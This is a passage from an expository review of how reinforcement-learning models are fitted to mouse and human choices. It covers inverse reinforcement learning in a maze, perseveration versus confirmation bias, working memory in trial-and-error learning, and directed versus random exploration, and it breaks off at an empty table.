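HIQL and PRISM make the problem worse by letting the reward depend on the action as well as the node. Any policy that gives every action some probability is then the right one for some reward. The analyst can find such a reward by setting each action's Q to the logarithm of its probability and solving the value equation for the reward. Adding any number to all the Q values at one node changes the rewards but not the policy. The labyrinth has 127 nodes, so each intention has 127 free numbers. A good prediction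 score shows that the policies describe the mouse, but all of these rewards would give the same score.

Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. They found an intention in which the mouse tended to switch spouts whether or not it had just received water. The mouse could find switching itself rewarding, or it could want only water and be checking whether the other spout has started giving water. An inferred reward would be more convincing if it predicted where mice go after the maze changes, for instance when a corridor is blocked, because rewards that fit the old routes equally well can lead to different new ones.

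The explore map could also reflect turning habits rather than a goal. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice had strong turning habits. They usually went forward through a junction instead of turning back, tended to alternate left and right turns, and mildly preferred a side branch to going straight on. A simulated walker with only these habits reproduced 51% of the variation in how often the mice with free water visited the different dead ends. DIRL attaches rewards to places, so it can describe a turning habit only by rewarding the places the habit leads to. To test this explanation, researchers could fit DIRL to the simulated walker's trips and see whether an explore map appears. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that mice find patrolling rewarding, and the turning habits may be how mice patrol, since these habits help them cover the maze with fewer repeat visits.

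### A mouse that does not yet know the maze

These fits to the labyrinth assume that the mouse already knows where every corridor leads, which was not true at the start of the night. When Ashwood, Jha and Pillow grouped similar trips, they excluded roughly the first 25 from each mouse, which they considered an advantage because they were not studying learning. But the thirsty mice discovered the port during those excluded trips. Ke and colleagues also assume that the mice acted optimally for their goals, because the mice began taking the best route to the water within the first hour.

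Fitting DIRL to the earliest trips would misleadingly infer the least interest in water when the mice were probably thirstiest. They had gone without water for up to 24 hours and had drunk little or nothing since. But a mouse's first walks to the port could take hundreds of steps, and if the model assumes that the mouse knows the way, it can explain such a detour only by a weak desire for water.

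Early wandering may also be useful to the mouse. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, studied mice in a rearrangeable three-dimensional labyrinth. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the mouse builds a picture of its surroundings. Under these methods, a mouse that surveys the maze to find water later would look like one that enjoys exploring for its own sake.

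The studies of learning rules in the wheel task give every drop a reward value of 1 and estimate how the policy changes, whereas the labyrinth studies assume that the mouse knows the maze and estimate how the reward changes. In both, a change in behaviour has to be explained by the part of the model that is allowed to vary. If a mouse goes to the port more directly as the night goes on, the change will be interpreted as learning the way under the first approach and as wanting water more under the second.

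Inverse rational control tries to estimate an animal's beliefs as well as its rewards. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow describe a version that Kwon and colleagues published in 2020, for animals that can observe only part of their situation. It infers the animal's subjective reward and the parameters that govern how its beliefs change. In the labyrinth, an important belief is whether the port has refilled. If a mouse thinks it will find water with probability p and values a drop at ρ, it expects a reward of pρ from a visit. A mouse with p = 0.5 and ρ = 2 therefore finds the port as attractive as a mouse with p = 1 and ρ = 1 does.

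The 90-second wait might make it possible to separate p from the value of a drop. If a mouse understands the wait, p should rise with the time since its last drop, while the value of a drop should change much more slowly, so an analyst could compare visits after short and long gaps. But many of the mice's fast runs to the port late in the night came too early and earned nothing, so the mice may not have understood the wait. The analyst would need to model what each mouse had learned about the port before estimating how much it wanted the water.

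### Dopamine as an outside check

Evidence other than the animal's choices could show whether the inferred rewards correspond to anything in the animal. The two groups of mice in the labyrinth are a weak test. The inferred reward at the port was high for the thirsty mice and no higher than at the average node for the others, as expected. But only the thirsty mice had water at their port, so the difference doesn't show that the method can detect thirst.

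Two overlapping teams have compared inferred rewards with dopamine. Both used the same recordings of other mice, which wandered around an empty arena with no explicit reward. A sensor tracked dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, and software divided the mice's movements into short units such as grooming or sniffing. Both analyses treat the current unit as the state and the next unit as the action, so each reward belongs to a transition, such as going from sniffing to grooming. Ke and colleagues fitted SWIRL with five modes and highlighted two in which the inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine at 0.40 and 0.48.

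*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) estimates a range of possible rewards for each transition instead of a single number. The paper illustrates why with a simulated risk-averse agent, which chose a port with a reliable reward over one with a variable reward in nine trips out of ten. The method recovered the variability of the second port's reward, which an earlier method missed, but it has to assume how strongly the agent dislikes risk. On the arena data, the average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, higher than when each transition had a single fixed reward.

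A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to only 9% of the variation in dopamine. It also supports the inferred rewards only if dopamine in this region tracks what the mouse values, and the wheel-task experiments by Liebana and colleagues suggest that dopamine there is not a general reward signal. Inferred rewards also tend to be higher for transitions that a mouse makes often, so a link between dopamine and frequent movements could produce the same correlation even if the mouse had no goal. Comparing dopamine with the raw frequency of each transition would show how much the inferred rewards add. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their method recovers a unique true reward.

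Changing the goal directly would be a better test. Researchers could let thirsty mice that know the maze drink different amounts before a trip, and then infer their rewards without using the amount each mouse drank. If the method measures desire, the inferred reward at the port should fall relative to the rewards elsewhere as the mouse drinks more. If all the inferred rewards shrink together, the mouse may only be choosing its turns less consistently.

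## When does repeating a choice look like valuing it?

The turning habits of mice in the labyrinth could be mistaken for an interest in exploring. In a bandit task, repetition is the habit most easily mistaken for a preference. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two laws of learning proposed by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. The law of effect holds that an action becomes more likely when a reward follows it, and the law of exercise holds that an action becomes more likely merely because the animal has performed it. Researchers model the law of effect with the delta rule. To model the law of exercise, they add a choice kernel, a running trace of past choices that adds to the log-odds of repeating them.

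### Two running averages

Each option has a kernel value, C, as well as an expected reward, Q. After each choice, the two values of the chosen option change as follows:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

C ← C + τ(1 − C)

The kernel value of the other option shrinks to (1 − τ)C. The parameter τ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old choices fade, and at τ = 1 only the last choice counts. The softmax then combines the two kinds of value:

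P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q(A) − Q(B)) − φ(C(A) − C(B))))

A positive φ makes the learner repeat recent choices, and a negative φ makes it alternate.

If a choice earns a reward of 1 and α equals τ, the update equations for Q and C are the same, so we can't tell from a run of rewarded choices whether reward or repetition is strengthening an option. Unrewarded choices are more informative because they lower Q and raise C, but a learner who has found the better option makes fewer of them. A learner who responds to reward also picks the better option more often, so that option usually ends up with both the higher Q and the higher C.

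### A bias the learner does not have

Suppose a learner ignores reward and repeats its last choice 73% of the time. In the equations, this learner has β = 0, τ = 1 and φ = 1. An analyst fits a value model without a choice kernel. The model codes a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and both values start at 0. The learner picks A and wins, then picks A again and loses. The table shows how likely three versions of the value model are to choose A next.

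| Value model | After the win | After the win and the loss |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 for wins and losses, β = 2 | 73% | 62% |
| α = 0.5 for wins and 0.1 for losses, β = 2 | 73% | 71% |
| α = 1 for wins and 0 for losses, β = 1 | 73% | 73% |

The last version matches the learner exactly while it keeps choosing A, because Q(A) jumps to 1 after the win and no loss can lower it. A small α for both outcomes, with a high β, could also explain staying after one loss, but it doesn't match the learner's choices after several wins. With α = 0.05 and β = 20, the model would repeat A 99% of the time after five wins, while the real learner still repeats it only 73% of the time. The value model can fit this behaviour only by learning slowly from losses, so the fit shows a bias towards learning from wins even though the learner ignores outcomes.

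The imitation fails when the learner first switches to B. The learner has a 73% chance of choosing B again, but the last version of the model predicts 50% if B has just produced a reward and 27% if it hasn't. Choices made soon after a switch can therefore reveal the mistake, though a short record may contain few of them.

### The dispute over learning rates

Psychologists have often found a higher learning rate for positive prediction errors than for negative ones, which they call a positivity bias. Some experiments also show people the outcome they would have got from the option they rejected. In these, people seem to learn more from good outcomes of the chosen option and from bad outcomes of the rejected one. This is a confirmation bias, because both kinds of outcome suggest that the choice was right. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*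 (Palminteri and Lebreton, 2022) argues that the asymmetry appears across contexts and species and makes learners too optimistic about their choices.

Katahira (2018) showed in simulations that perseveration can produce a false asymmetry of this kind. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) then looked for it in the choices of 143 people online. Each person made 192 choices seeing only the chosen option's outcome, and another 192 seeing both outcomes. Using a model with separate learning rates and no kernel, they found a strong bias in both conditions. When they added a kernel, the bias was no longer detectable in either (p = 0.59 and p = 0.36). The kernel had to cover several past choices, because some bias remained when it covered only the last one. Of six models, the one with a kernel and no asymmetry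 predicted best when people saw both outcomes. When people saw only one, it tied with a hybrid model that had both a kernel and separate learning rates.

Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed two older datasets. In the first, which Palminteri and colleagues published in 2017 with 20 people in each condition, adding the kernel removed the positivity bias (p = 0.88) but left a smaller confirmation bias (p = 0.03). In the second, from Niv and colleagues, 16 people learned more from disappointing outcomes than from good ones. This asymmetry remained when the model included the kernel, whose weight was close to zero, so perseveration cannot explain every difference between learning rates.

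Palminteri responded with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022), which covers nine experiments, 363 people and 126,192 trials. Adding a kernel significantly reduced the confirmation bias, but the bias remained significant in most of the experiments and in the pooled data from all nine.

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, question whether adding a kernel is enough. They took ten experiments from the same four papers and fitted a model with a kernel and equal learning rates to each participant's choices. They then used these fits to simulate participants who repeated choices but had no confirmation bias. When they fitted the hybrid model to the simulated choices, the fits still showed a confirmation bias in nearly every experiment.

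Part of the problem was that the earlier papers used a prior that pulled φ towards zero. This made the estimates of perseveration too low, so the fitted model accounted for the leftover repetition with unequal learning rates. Fitting by maximum likelihood reduced the false bias but did not remove it. In simulations of one common task, the bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials, and most of these experiments had a few hundred.

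Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the bias in the real data with the false bias in the simulations. The real bias was significantly larger in five of the ten experiments when they measured it as the difference between the two learning rates, and in four when they divided that difference by the sum of the rates. It was significantly larger on both measures in only three experiments, and on neither measure in either condition of the 143-person experiment. Across all ten experiments, the bias was still larger than perseveration would produce (p < 0.001), with a difference in learning rates of around 0.1.

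The new test may miss some real biases. Sugawara and Katahira found that fitting a model with equal learning rates to a biased learner produces false perseveration. If the participants were biased, the simulated participants would therefore repeat their choices too much, and the real bias would have to exceed a threshold that was too high. So the pooled result is fairly good evidence that some asymmetry exists, but the failures in single experiments are weaker evidence that it doesn't. Comparisons between patients and controls are less secure. Vidal-Perez and colleagues warn that if people with obsessive-compulsive disorder simply repeat choices more, a fit could make it look as if they learn less from bad outcomes.

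### Learning that slows down

Repetition can also increase without perseveration or bias. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, considers a learner that uses Bayes' rule to estimate how often each option pays, starting with every payoff probability equally likely. After s wins in n outcomes, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). A little algebra shows that the next outcome changes this estimate exactly as the delta rule would with

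α = 1/(n + 3)

The learning rate is the same for wins and losses, but it falls from 0.33 for the first outcome to 0.04 for the twenty-first. A preference that forms early can therefore persist through a series of later losses. When Godara fitted a model with constant learning rates to such a learner's choices, the estimates showed a confirmation bias.

In *Genuine Learning Biases Persist After Accounting for Temporally Decreasing Learning Rates* (2025), Cecchi and Palminteri tested this explanation on six datasets. Models with a bias predicted choices better than models with falling learning rates, and the bias persisted in models that had both. In *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri* (2026), Godara objects that they applied a rule designed for stable payoffs to blocks in which the payoffs reversed, where it was bound to fit badly. Godara adds that rejecting one form of decay does not rule out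 others, since people may speed up their learning again when they suspect a change. That is true, but it makes the explanation hard to refute unless its supporters specify in advance how the rate should vary.

A positivity bias, which means learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones, could be useful. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated 200 generations of learners, in which the least accurate 5% left no descendants and the most accurate 5% left two each. When the options paid 25% and 75% of the time and the starting parameters were random, a positivity bias evolved in all 100 runs and perseveration evolved in 36. When the options paid 45% and 95% of the time, however, learners in most runs evolved to learn more from bad outcomes. These simulations make a positivity bias less surprising, but they do not show which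 process operates in people.

### Habits without value

Many models treat a habit as a stored value, Q, that the learner built up from past rewards and now acts on without thinking ahead. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) returns to an older view, in which habits form because recent actions are directly strengthened, and don't encode the outcomes of those actions. A choice kernel works the same way. Reward still has an indirect influence, because people tend to repeat rewarded actions. The paper's evidence comes from simulations, so it shows only that habits could form this way.

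If habits carry no value, the kernel's part of a choice provides no information about what someone wants. Suppose a person now values A and B equally but chose A for months, so that C(A) − C(B) is 0.9. With φ = 1.5, the kernel adds 1.35 to the log-odds of A, and the person chooses it 79% of the time. An analyst who knows that β is 5 but leaves out the kernel will conclude that A is worth 0.27 more than B. *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2019) touches on a practical consequence of the theory. Learning that an outcome is worth less should be enough to change a habit if habits are stored values, but if they are value-free, the person also has to practise doing something else.

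An analyst may still have reason to keep the kernel. Repeating an action may make it easier, and preferring the easier action is a real preference. Some psychologists believe that choosing an option makes people like it more. Some effects of earlier trials that look like habit may come from reward. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* examined six datasets from mice, rats and people, and found that past rewards influenced the next choice specifically when the previous decision had been difficult. Models that learn from reward and take confidence into account could explain this pattern.

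### A separate process in mice

Lebedeva and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that perseveration is a separate process. Ten mice turned a wheel left or right after a tone. One direction was rewarded on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped after each block, with most blocks lasting 125 to 175 trials. The mice earned a reward on 62% of trials, compared with 77% for an ideal observer. After a swap, the mice took about 11 trials to choose the better side half the time, while the ideal observer took about two.

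The researchers compared 13 models on held-out choices. The best five were statistically indistinguishable, and all included perseveration. The simplest of the five adds together two running averages, one of past choices and one that favours rewarded turns and counts against unrewarded ones. The first average's maximum influence was 3.67 times the second's. With the fitted learning rates, making a turn pushed the mouse towards repeating it about 2.8 times as strongly as a failure pushed it away. Most failures would therefore still have encouraged repetition, and a negative baseline has the same effect in the policy-gradient fits.

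Recordings and interventions also point to two processes. Before the tone, activity in the anterior secondary motor cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps prepare movements, reflected the average of past choices but not the reward-based average. When the researchers silenced this region while the mice were choosing, the mice repeated their choices less often, and a choice made during the silencing had less influence on the next one. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex after outcomes, on every trial for half a session, slowed learning after a swap. The separation isn't complete, because silencing the motor region also reduced the influence of past rewards on the current choice.

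Mice that perseverated strongly may still have cared about water. In simulations with the fitted parameters, reducing perseveration lowered the reward rate, because the mice's reward learning was too weak to keep them on the better side. Repeating a choice also lost them little reward because the blocks were long, and the same mice might repeat less in a task that changed more often.

### Experiments that separate the two

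Having the computer make some of the choices can separate choosing from being rewarded. The participant then learns how rewarding an option is without having chosen it, so Q changes but C does not, if only the person's own choices count towards C. In *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* (Chambon and colleagues, 2020), the confirmation bias appeared for free choices but not for forced ones. A real confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but fitting a model without a kernel would also produce a false bias only for free choices, because those are the ones people repeat. Forced choices therefore help most when the model also includes a kernel.

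Showing the outcomes of both options helps for a similar reason. Participants can learn about each option equally well whichever they choose, while the kernel still depends on their own choices. But showing both outcomes is not enough by itself, since in Sugawara and Katahira's data, estimates from the model without a kernel showed the clearest bias when people saw both outcomes.

Simpler behavioural tests don't always separate confirmation bias from perseveration either. Both should make people slow to adapt when payoffs reverse. A strong enough confirmation bias should also make people prefer a gamble to a safe option with the same average payoff, whereas perseveration favours the safe option. But in simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, the preference for the gamble appeared only when the bias was larger than the 0.1 they estimate for real participants.

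Another proposed experiment has four options. Two good options pay 2 points on average and two bad ones pay 1, and in each pair one option has more variable payoffs. Participants first choose between a good and a bad option and see the outcomes of both. Later they choose between options with equal averages, without seeing any outcomes. Someone with a confirmation bias overweights the best results of the good options, which they usually choose, and the worst results of the bad ones, which they usually reject. They should then prefer the more variable good option and the less variable bad one. Perseveration should produce no preference, because participants will have chosen the two options in each test pair about equally often. Someone who likes risk would prefer the more variable option in both pairs.

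The design has only been simulated so far, and the effect would probably be small. With learning rates of 0.4 and 0.3 and the standard deviations that Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest, the variable good option would be only about 0.06 points more attractive than the steady one.

Devaluation is the most direct test of whether an action still reflects what an animal wants. The researcher trains an animal to press a lever for food, lets it eat that food until it is full, and then tests it without delivering any more. An animal that keeps pressing is not acting on the food's current value. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) describes this insensitivity as a hallmark of habits. But continued pressing doesn't show whether the habit relies on a stored value, because a Q value learned when the animal was hungry would also stay high until the animal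 experienced the outcome again. It could help to add a stage in which each press delivers the unwanted food. The Q value should then fall with every press, while a choice kernel would continue to strengthen the action.

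## How much of human trial-and-error learning is working memory?

Someone who presses a key and wins can press it again simply by remembering the win. This doesn't require a running average of past rewards, but a delta rule with a high learning rate can produce similar choices. Working memory is the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind for a short time. To find out how much learning depends on it, psychologists give people more to remember than they can hold.

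### Two to six pictures

In each block of the task, a participant sees a new set of pictures from one category, such as animals, and learns by trial and error which of three keys goes with each picture. The pictures appear one at a time in a mixed order, usually 10 to 15 times each. The feedback is always truthful, and the correct key for a picture stays the same throughout the block. The number of pictures varies between blocks, usually from two to six.

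People perform almost as well as possible when a block has two pictures, and they improve more gradually the more pictures it has. A delta-rule learner should instead learn about a cat equally fast whether the block contains one other animal or five, because it keeps a separate value for each key under each picture. In *Working Memory Load Strengthens Reward Prediction Errors*, Collins, Ciullo and colleagues (2017) tested 26 people on blocks of one to six pictures. Participants made more errors when a block had more pictures and when more trials had passed since they last got the same picture right. Both effects weakened as correct answers accumulated.

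Collins and Frank (2012), in *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?*, explained such results with a mixture of two processes. The slow process is the delta rule. The fast process stores the latest outcome of each key under each picture in full, as if its learning rate were 1, but what it stores fades with every trial that passes. The probability of pressing a key is

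P = w × P(memory) + (1 − w) × P(slow)

and the memory weight is

w = ρ_wm × min(1, K/n)

Here n is the number of pictures in the block and K is the person's capacity, the number of pictures they can hold in mind. The parameter ρ_wm, between 0 and 1, is their overall reliance on memory and is unrelated to reward sensitivity, ρ. If n is no larger than K, w stays at its maximum. When n exceeds K, w falls with each extra picture because the person is less likely to be holding the one on the screen in memory.

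Suppose a person has K = 3, ρ_wm = 0.9, α = 0.1 and β = 8, and all values start at 0. After one correct answer, memory selects the right key every time. The slow process has a value of 0.1 for that key and 0 for the other two, so it selects the right key 53% of the time. With two pictures, w is 0.9, and the person repeats the correct answer with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.53, or 95%. With six pictures, w is 0.45 and the probability is 74%. The last column of the table gives the learning rate at which a pure delta rule with the same β would match each probability.

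| Pictures in the block | Memory weight | Repeats the correct key | α in a pure delta-rule fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 85% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 78% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 74% | 0.22 |

The true α is 0.1 in every row. The pure delta-rule fit overestimates it by a factor of two to five and makes it look as if the person learns more slowly when there is more to learn.

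Collins and colleagues compared the mixture with a delta rule that had a separate learning rate for each number of pictures. The mixture had a better AIC for 21 of the 26 people, with two fewer parameters. Separate learning rates can reproduce the slower learning in large blocks, but not the way the effect of a delay shrinks with practice. The fitted capacity averaged about four pictures. People with a higher fitted learning rate tended to have faster memory decay (correlation 0.77), which may mean that the fit doesn't fully separate the two processes.

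### Learning quickly and forgetting

If two processes exist, a test given after working memory has emptied should reveal the slow one alone. Collins (2018), in *The Tortoise and the Hare*, trained 85 students on blocks of three or six pictures, gave them an unrelated task for about 11 minutes, and then gave them a surprise test on 54 of the pictures, without feedback. By the end of training, the students had been more accurate on pictures from the small blocks, but on the test, 58 of the 85 did better on pictures from the large blocks (p = 0.001). This was also true for pictures that a student had answered correctly on all of the last six presentations, so the result doesn't depend on how well the students had learned the pictures.

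Two independent processes can't explain this reversal. The slow process would have received at least as many rewards in the small blocks, so it should have learned those pictures at least as well. Collins therefore proposed that memory contributes to the expectation that the slow process learns from. The prediction error becomes

r − (w × W + (1 − w) × Q)

where W is the outcome that memory predicts. When the person in the worked example answers the same picture correctly a second time, memory already expects the reward. With two pictures the prediction error is only 0.09, and with six it is about 0.5. If memory stays perfect, then after ten correct answers Q is 0.18 in the small block and 0.46 in the large one. The slow process alone would then choose the right key 67% of the time for a picture from the small block and 95% for one from the large block.

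A model in which memory lowers the slow process's learning rate, instead of its prediction error, predicted the students' choices equally well. Long-term memory may also have helped the students on the test. The reversal is good evidence that people retain less of what they learn quickly, but it doesn't show how this happens.

Brain scans are consistent with the idea that memory shrinks prediction errors. In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, activity in the striatum followed prediction errors more strongly in blocks with more pictures (p = 0.026, 21 people with usable scans), and the increase was larger in people who relied more on memory. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* changed the load without changing what people had to learn, by having 56 participants do a learning task with and without a second task that occupied working memory. The extra load made learning slower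 and more incremental, and strengthened the prediction-error signal in the striatum.

### Which process a drug or an illness affects

An ordinary delta-rule fit gives a person with poor memory a low learning rate, so researchers could mistake a patient's memory problem for a learning problem. The mixture model has changed the interpretation of schizophrenia by separating the two. According to *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age*, patients' apparent learning deficits on the picture task were entirely due to working memory.

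Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, have since revised that conclusion by adding response times to the model. Response times can help identify which process produced a choice when memory and slow learning favour the same key, which can't be determined from the choice alone. Slow learning should make responses gradually faster, especially in large blocks. In data from 87 healthy people and 67 patients with schizophrenia, the patients' memories decayed faster (0.37 per trial, against 0.10). Their slow learning rate was also lower (0.0045, against 0.0073), a difference that fits to the same people's choices alone had not found. Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors, so the lower rate could come from treatment.

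The choice-only fits also overestimated the slow learning rate in healthy people. Bera and colleagues checked this with a later test in which participants chose the more rewarding of two pictures they had learned about in different blocks. They fitted neither model to the test data. The choice-only model predicted accuracy 4.9 percentage points too high on average, and the model with response times predicted it 1.9 points too low. The model with response times also gave better-calibrated probabilities, but its advantage in predicting individual choices across the whole test was not significant.

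Dopamine seems to affect both working memory and slow reinforcement learning. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* measured dopamine production in 100 people and gave them two drugs. People who produced more dopamine relied more on working memory. Methylphenidate, a stimulant, raised the learning rate of the slow process, while sulpiride, a dopamine blocker, made people rely less on working memory and made their memories decay faster. Collins and Frank linked one gene to working memory capacity and another to the learning rate of the slow process, but associations with single genes in samples of this size often fail to replicate.

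### Is the slow process learning values?

All of these studies assume that the slow process learns values. Collins (2025) questions this in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, using seven datasets from 594 people, including children, older adults and patients with schizophrenia. The argument is based on people's errors. With three keys, each picture has two wrong answers, so when someone makes an error, the analyst can count how often they have made that error before and how often they have made the other one. A process that learns from failure should make people avoid the error they have made more often.

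In small blocks, people avoided the error they had already made more often. With six pictures, this avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets, the errors people made late in a large block were ones they had already made more often than the alternative. There was a hint of this in the 2018 test, where students who got a picture wrong chose the error they had made less often during training only 27% of the time.

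A mixture of memory and value learning couldn't reproduce this pattern, even if the slow process learned nothing from failures. Memory still guides some choices in large blocks, and it steers people away from known errors. Adding enough noise to hide that avoidance would make the model far less accurate than people were. The slow process therefore has to push people toward the errors that memory helps them avoid. In Collins's model, this process is a value-free habit that works like a choice kernel with a separate trace for each picture.

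If both models start at 1/3 and have a learning rate of 0.1, pressing a wrong key twice lowers its value in the delta rule to 0.27 but raises its strength as a habit to 0.46. The mixture of memory and habit had the best AIC in all six datasets with truthful feedback, and in a seventh, with 34 people, in which the correct key produced positive feedback on only 77% or 92% of trials.

A habit process that ignores reward can't learn which key is correct by itself. But if memory leads the person to choose the correct key more often, the habit of choosing it gets stronger. Collins simulated this in a two-armed bandit. On its own, the habit process performed at chance. When a simple memory of each option's last outcome guided half of the choices, the habit process developed preferences that resembled those of a value learner. Most bandit tasks have only two options, and so only one possible error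 on each choice, which rules out the analysis of errors that revealed the habit in the picture task.

The evidence against slow value learning is weaker than the evidence for working memory. In the winning model for truthful feedback, people can learn less after an error than after a correct answer. The strength of a habit then still carries some information about reward, even though errors never weaken it. A model that combined memory, habit and value learning had a worse AIC but also reproduced the pattern of errors, so Collins doesn't rule out a small contribution from value learning. Value learning may also matter more in tasks where people must average over many uncertain outcomes. The probabilistic dataset is evidence against this, but it comes from only one experiment.

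In the test by Bera and colleagues, people could often pick out the picture that had earned more reward, long after that information had left working memory. This seems to favour value learning, but habit could produce the same result. People form one strong habit for a picture they usually answer correctly and several weaker ones for a picture on which they make many errors, and they may prefer the picture with the stronger habit. A better test would compare two pictures that a person had answered equally consistently but that had earned different amounts of reward. A value learner should prefer the picture that earned more, whereas habit gives no reason to prefer either.

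### What a fitted value measures

Memory distorts estimates of what people want as well as estimates of how they learn. Suppose the analyst in the worked example holds α at its true value of 0.1 and β at 8, and fits the reward sensitivity ρ instead. A correct answer will then seem to be worth 4.6 to the person in a block of two pictures and 2.2 in a block of six. The same error affects comparisons between people. Suppose a second person differs from the first only in having a memory capacity of five pictures. In a block of six, this person repeats a correct answer 88% of the time and the fitted ρ is 3.4, so they will seem to want to be right about 50% more than the first person does.

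Including memory in the model corrects this error, but choices made from memory reveal little about how much someone wants the reward. Someone who remembers the right key will press it if being right matters to them at all. At β = 8, a memory process that stores a reward as 1 picks the right key 99.9% of the time, and halving that value only lowers this to 96%. Most of the information about how much people want the reward therefore has to come from the slow process. If that process is a habit, it mainly reflects which keys they have pressed in the past.

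People may rely on recent outcomes in ordinary bandit tasks too. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) used an automated search to find programs that predict people's choices among four options giving 1 to 100 points. The best program seemed to update the chosen option's value gradually, but this update could be exchanged for a simpler rule that replaces the old value with the latest reward. Suppose an option has given 80 points many times and then gives 20. A delta rule with α = 0.3 lowers its value to 62, while the replacement rule lowers it to 20. A person who follows the replacement rule and leaves the option may still know that it usually gives high rewards, so the fitted value describes the latest reward better than it describes the person's opinion of the option.

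The same problem may arise with mice. *Adolescent and adult mice use both incremental reinforcement learning and short term memory* reports that mice combine the two processes when they learn which action goes with which odour. A high learning rate fitted to a mouse's choices could therefore also reflect memory of the last few trials.

The memory weight may depend partly on what people want, because holding things in mind takes effort. Someone who cares more about the points might rehearse more of the pictures, which would raise the fitted K or ρ_wm. Researchers could check this by changing the payment for a correct answer between blocks with the same number of pictures. If the memory weight rises with the payment, a difference in memory weight between two people could come from how much they can remember or from how much they want to be right.

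## When is an unexpected choice exploration and not a preference?

A person can remember exactly what two slot machines have paid and still pick the one that paid less, to learn more about it. A model that assumes every choice aims for the most immediate reward will lead researchers to infer, wrongly, that the person prefers that machine. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of exploration. In directed exploration, people add a bonus to the value of the option they know less about. In random exploration, their choices become noisier when exploring is useful, so they sometimes pick the lower-valued option by chance. Some of rats' lapses on easy trials may also be exploration.

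### A bonus for the less-known option

Suppose a person has seen option A pay three times, with a mean of 50 points, and option B pay once, with 45 points. If the person gives the less-known option an information bonus λ, the softmax becomes

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(M(B) − M(A) + λ)))

where M is the mean payoff seen so far and β is the slope, the amount that each point of difference adds to the log-odds. With β = 0.1 and λ = 8, the log-odds of B are 0.1 × (−5 + 8) = 0.3, and the person picks B 57% of the time. Without the bonus, the figure would be 38%. An analyst who knows β but leaves out the bonus has to explain the 57% by values alone, and will conclude that the person likes B better by 3 points. That conclusion will soon predict the wrong choices, because the bonus disappears once the person knows B as well as A.

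Bonuses are hard to measure in an ordinary bandit task because people mostly choose the better option, so the option they know less about is usually also the worse one. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) designed the horizon task to remove this correlation. Each game has two machines whose average payoffs differ by 4 to 30 points, and single payoffs vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8. The computer dictates the first four plays, which are split evenly between the machines in some games and three to one in others. The person then makes either one or six free choices, and knows from the start how many. All the payoffs stay on the screen, so memory matters less than in most bandit tasks.

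The evidence comes from the first free choice in each game. New information is useless if this choice is also the last, but it can improve five later choices if the game has six free choices. A preference for uncertain outcomes should affect the first choice equally in both kinds of game.

Thirty-one Princeton students played 320 games each. With six choices left, they were indifferent between the machines when the less-known one had given about 8 points less, which is the bonus in the worked example. Of the 30 students analyzed, 25 had a larger bonus in long games than in short ones, and 28 chose more noisily in long games. The bonus was somewhat larger than the one that would have earned the most points, and the best strategy has no noise.

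*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) found both changes again in 65 students. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* (2026) used a different bandit task and found that people with more choices left to make picked the high-value option less often and picked novel and low-value options more often.

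### A slope that depends on uncertainty

The horizon task controls how useful exploring is. Another approach, which Gershman developed in 2018, uses how uncertain the person is about each option. The uncertainty σ is the standard deviation of the person's estimate of an option's average payoff, and it shrinks as the person sees the option pay more often. The probability of choosing A is

P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

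Here V is the difference in value, Q(A) − Q(B). RU is the relative uncertainty, σ(A) − σ(B), and TU is the total uncertainty, √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²). Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability much as the softmax does. The RU term is the information bonus, and it moves the point at which the person is indifferent. The TU term makes the slope flatter when the person is unsure about both options. Setting w₂ and w₃ to zero leaves ordinary softmax exploration, as *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* explains.

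Thompson sampling is a pure case of random exploration. For each option, the person draws one possible average payoff at random from their beliefs, then picks the option with the higher draw. This gives P(A) = Φ(V/TU). The table shows how often this person picks the worse of two options when single payoffs have a standard deviation of 8 and the averages so far differ by 5 points. The last column gives the slope that an ordinary softmax would need to match that rate.

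| Payoffs seen from each option | Total uncertainty | Picks the worse option | Matching softmax slope |
|---|---|---|---|
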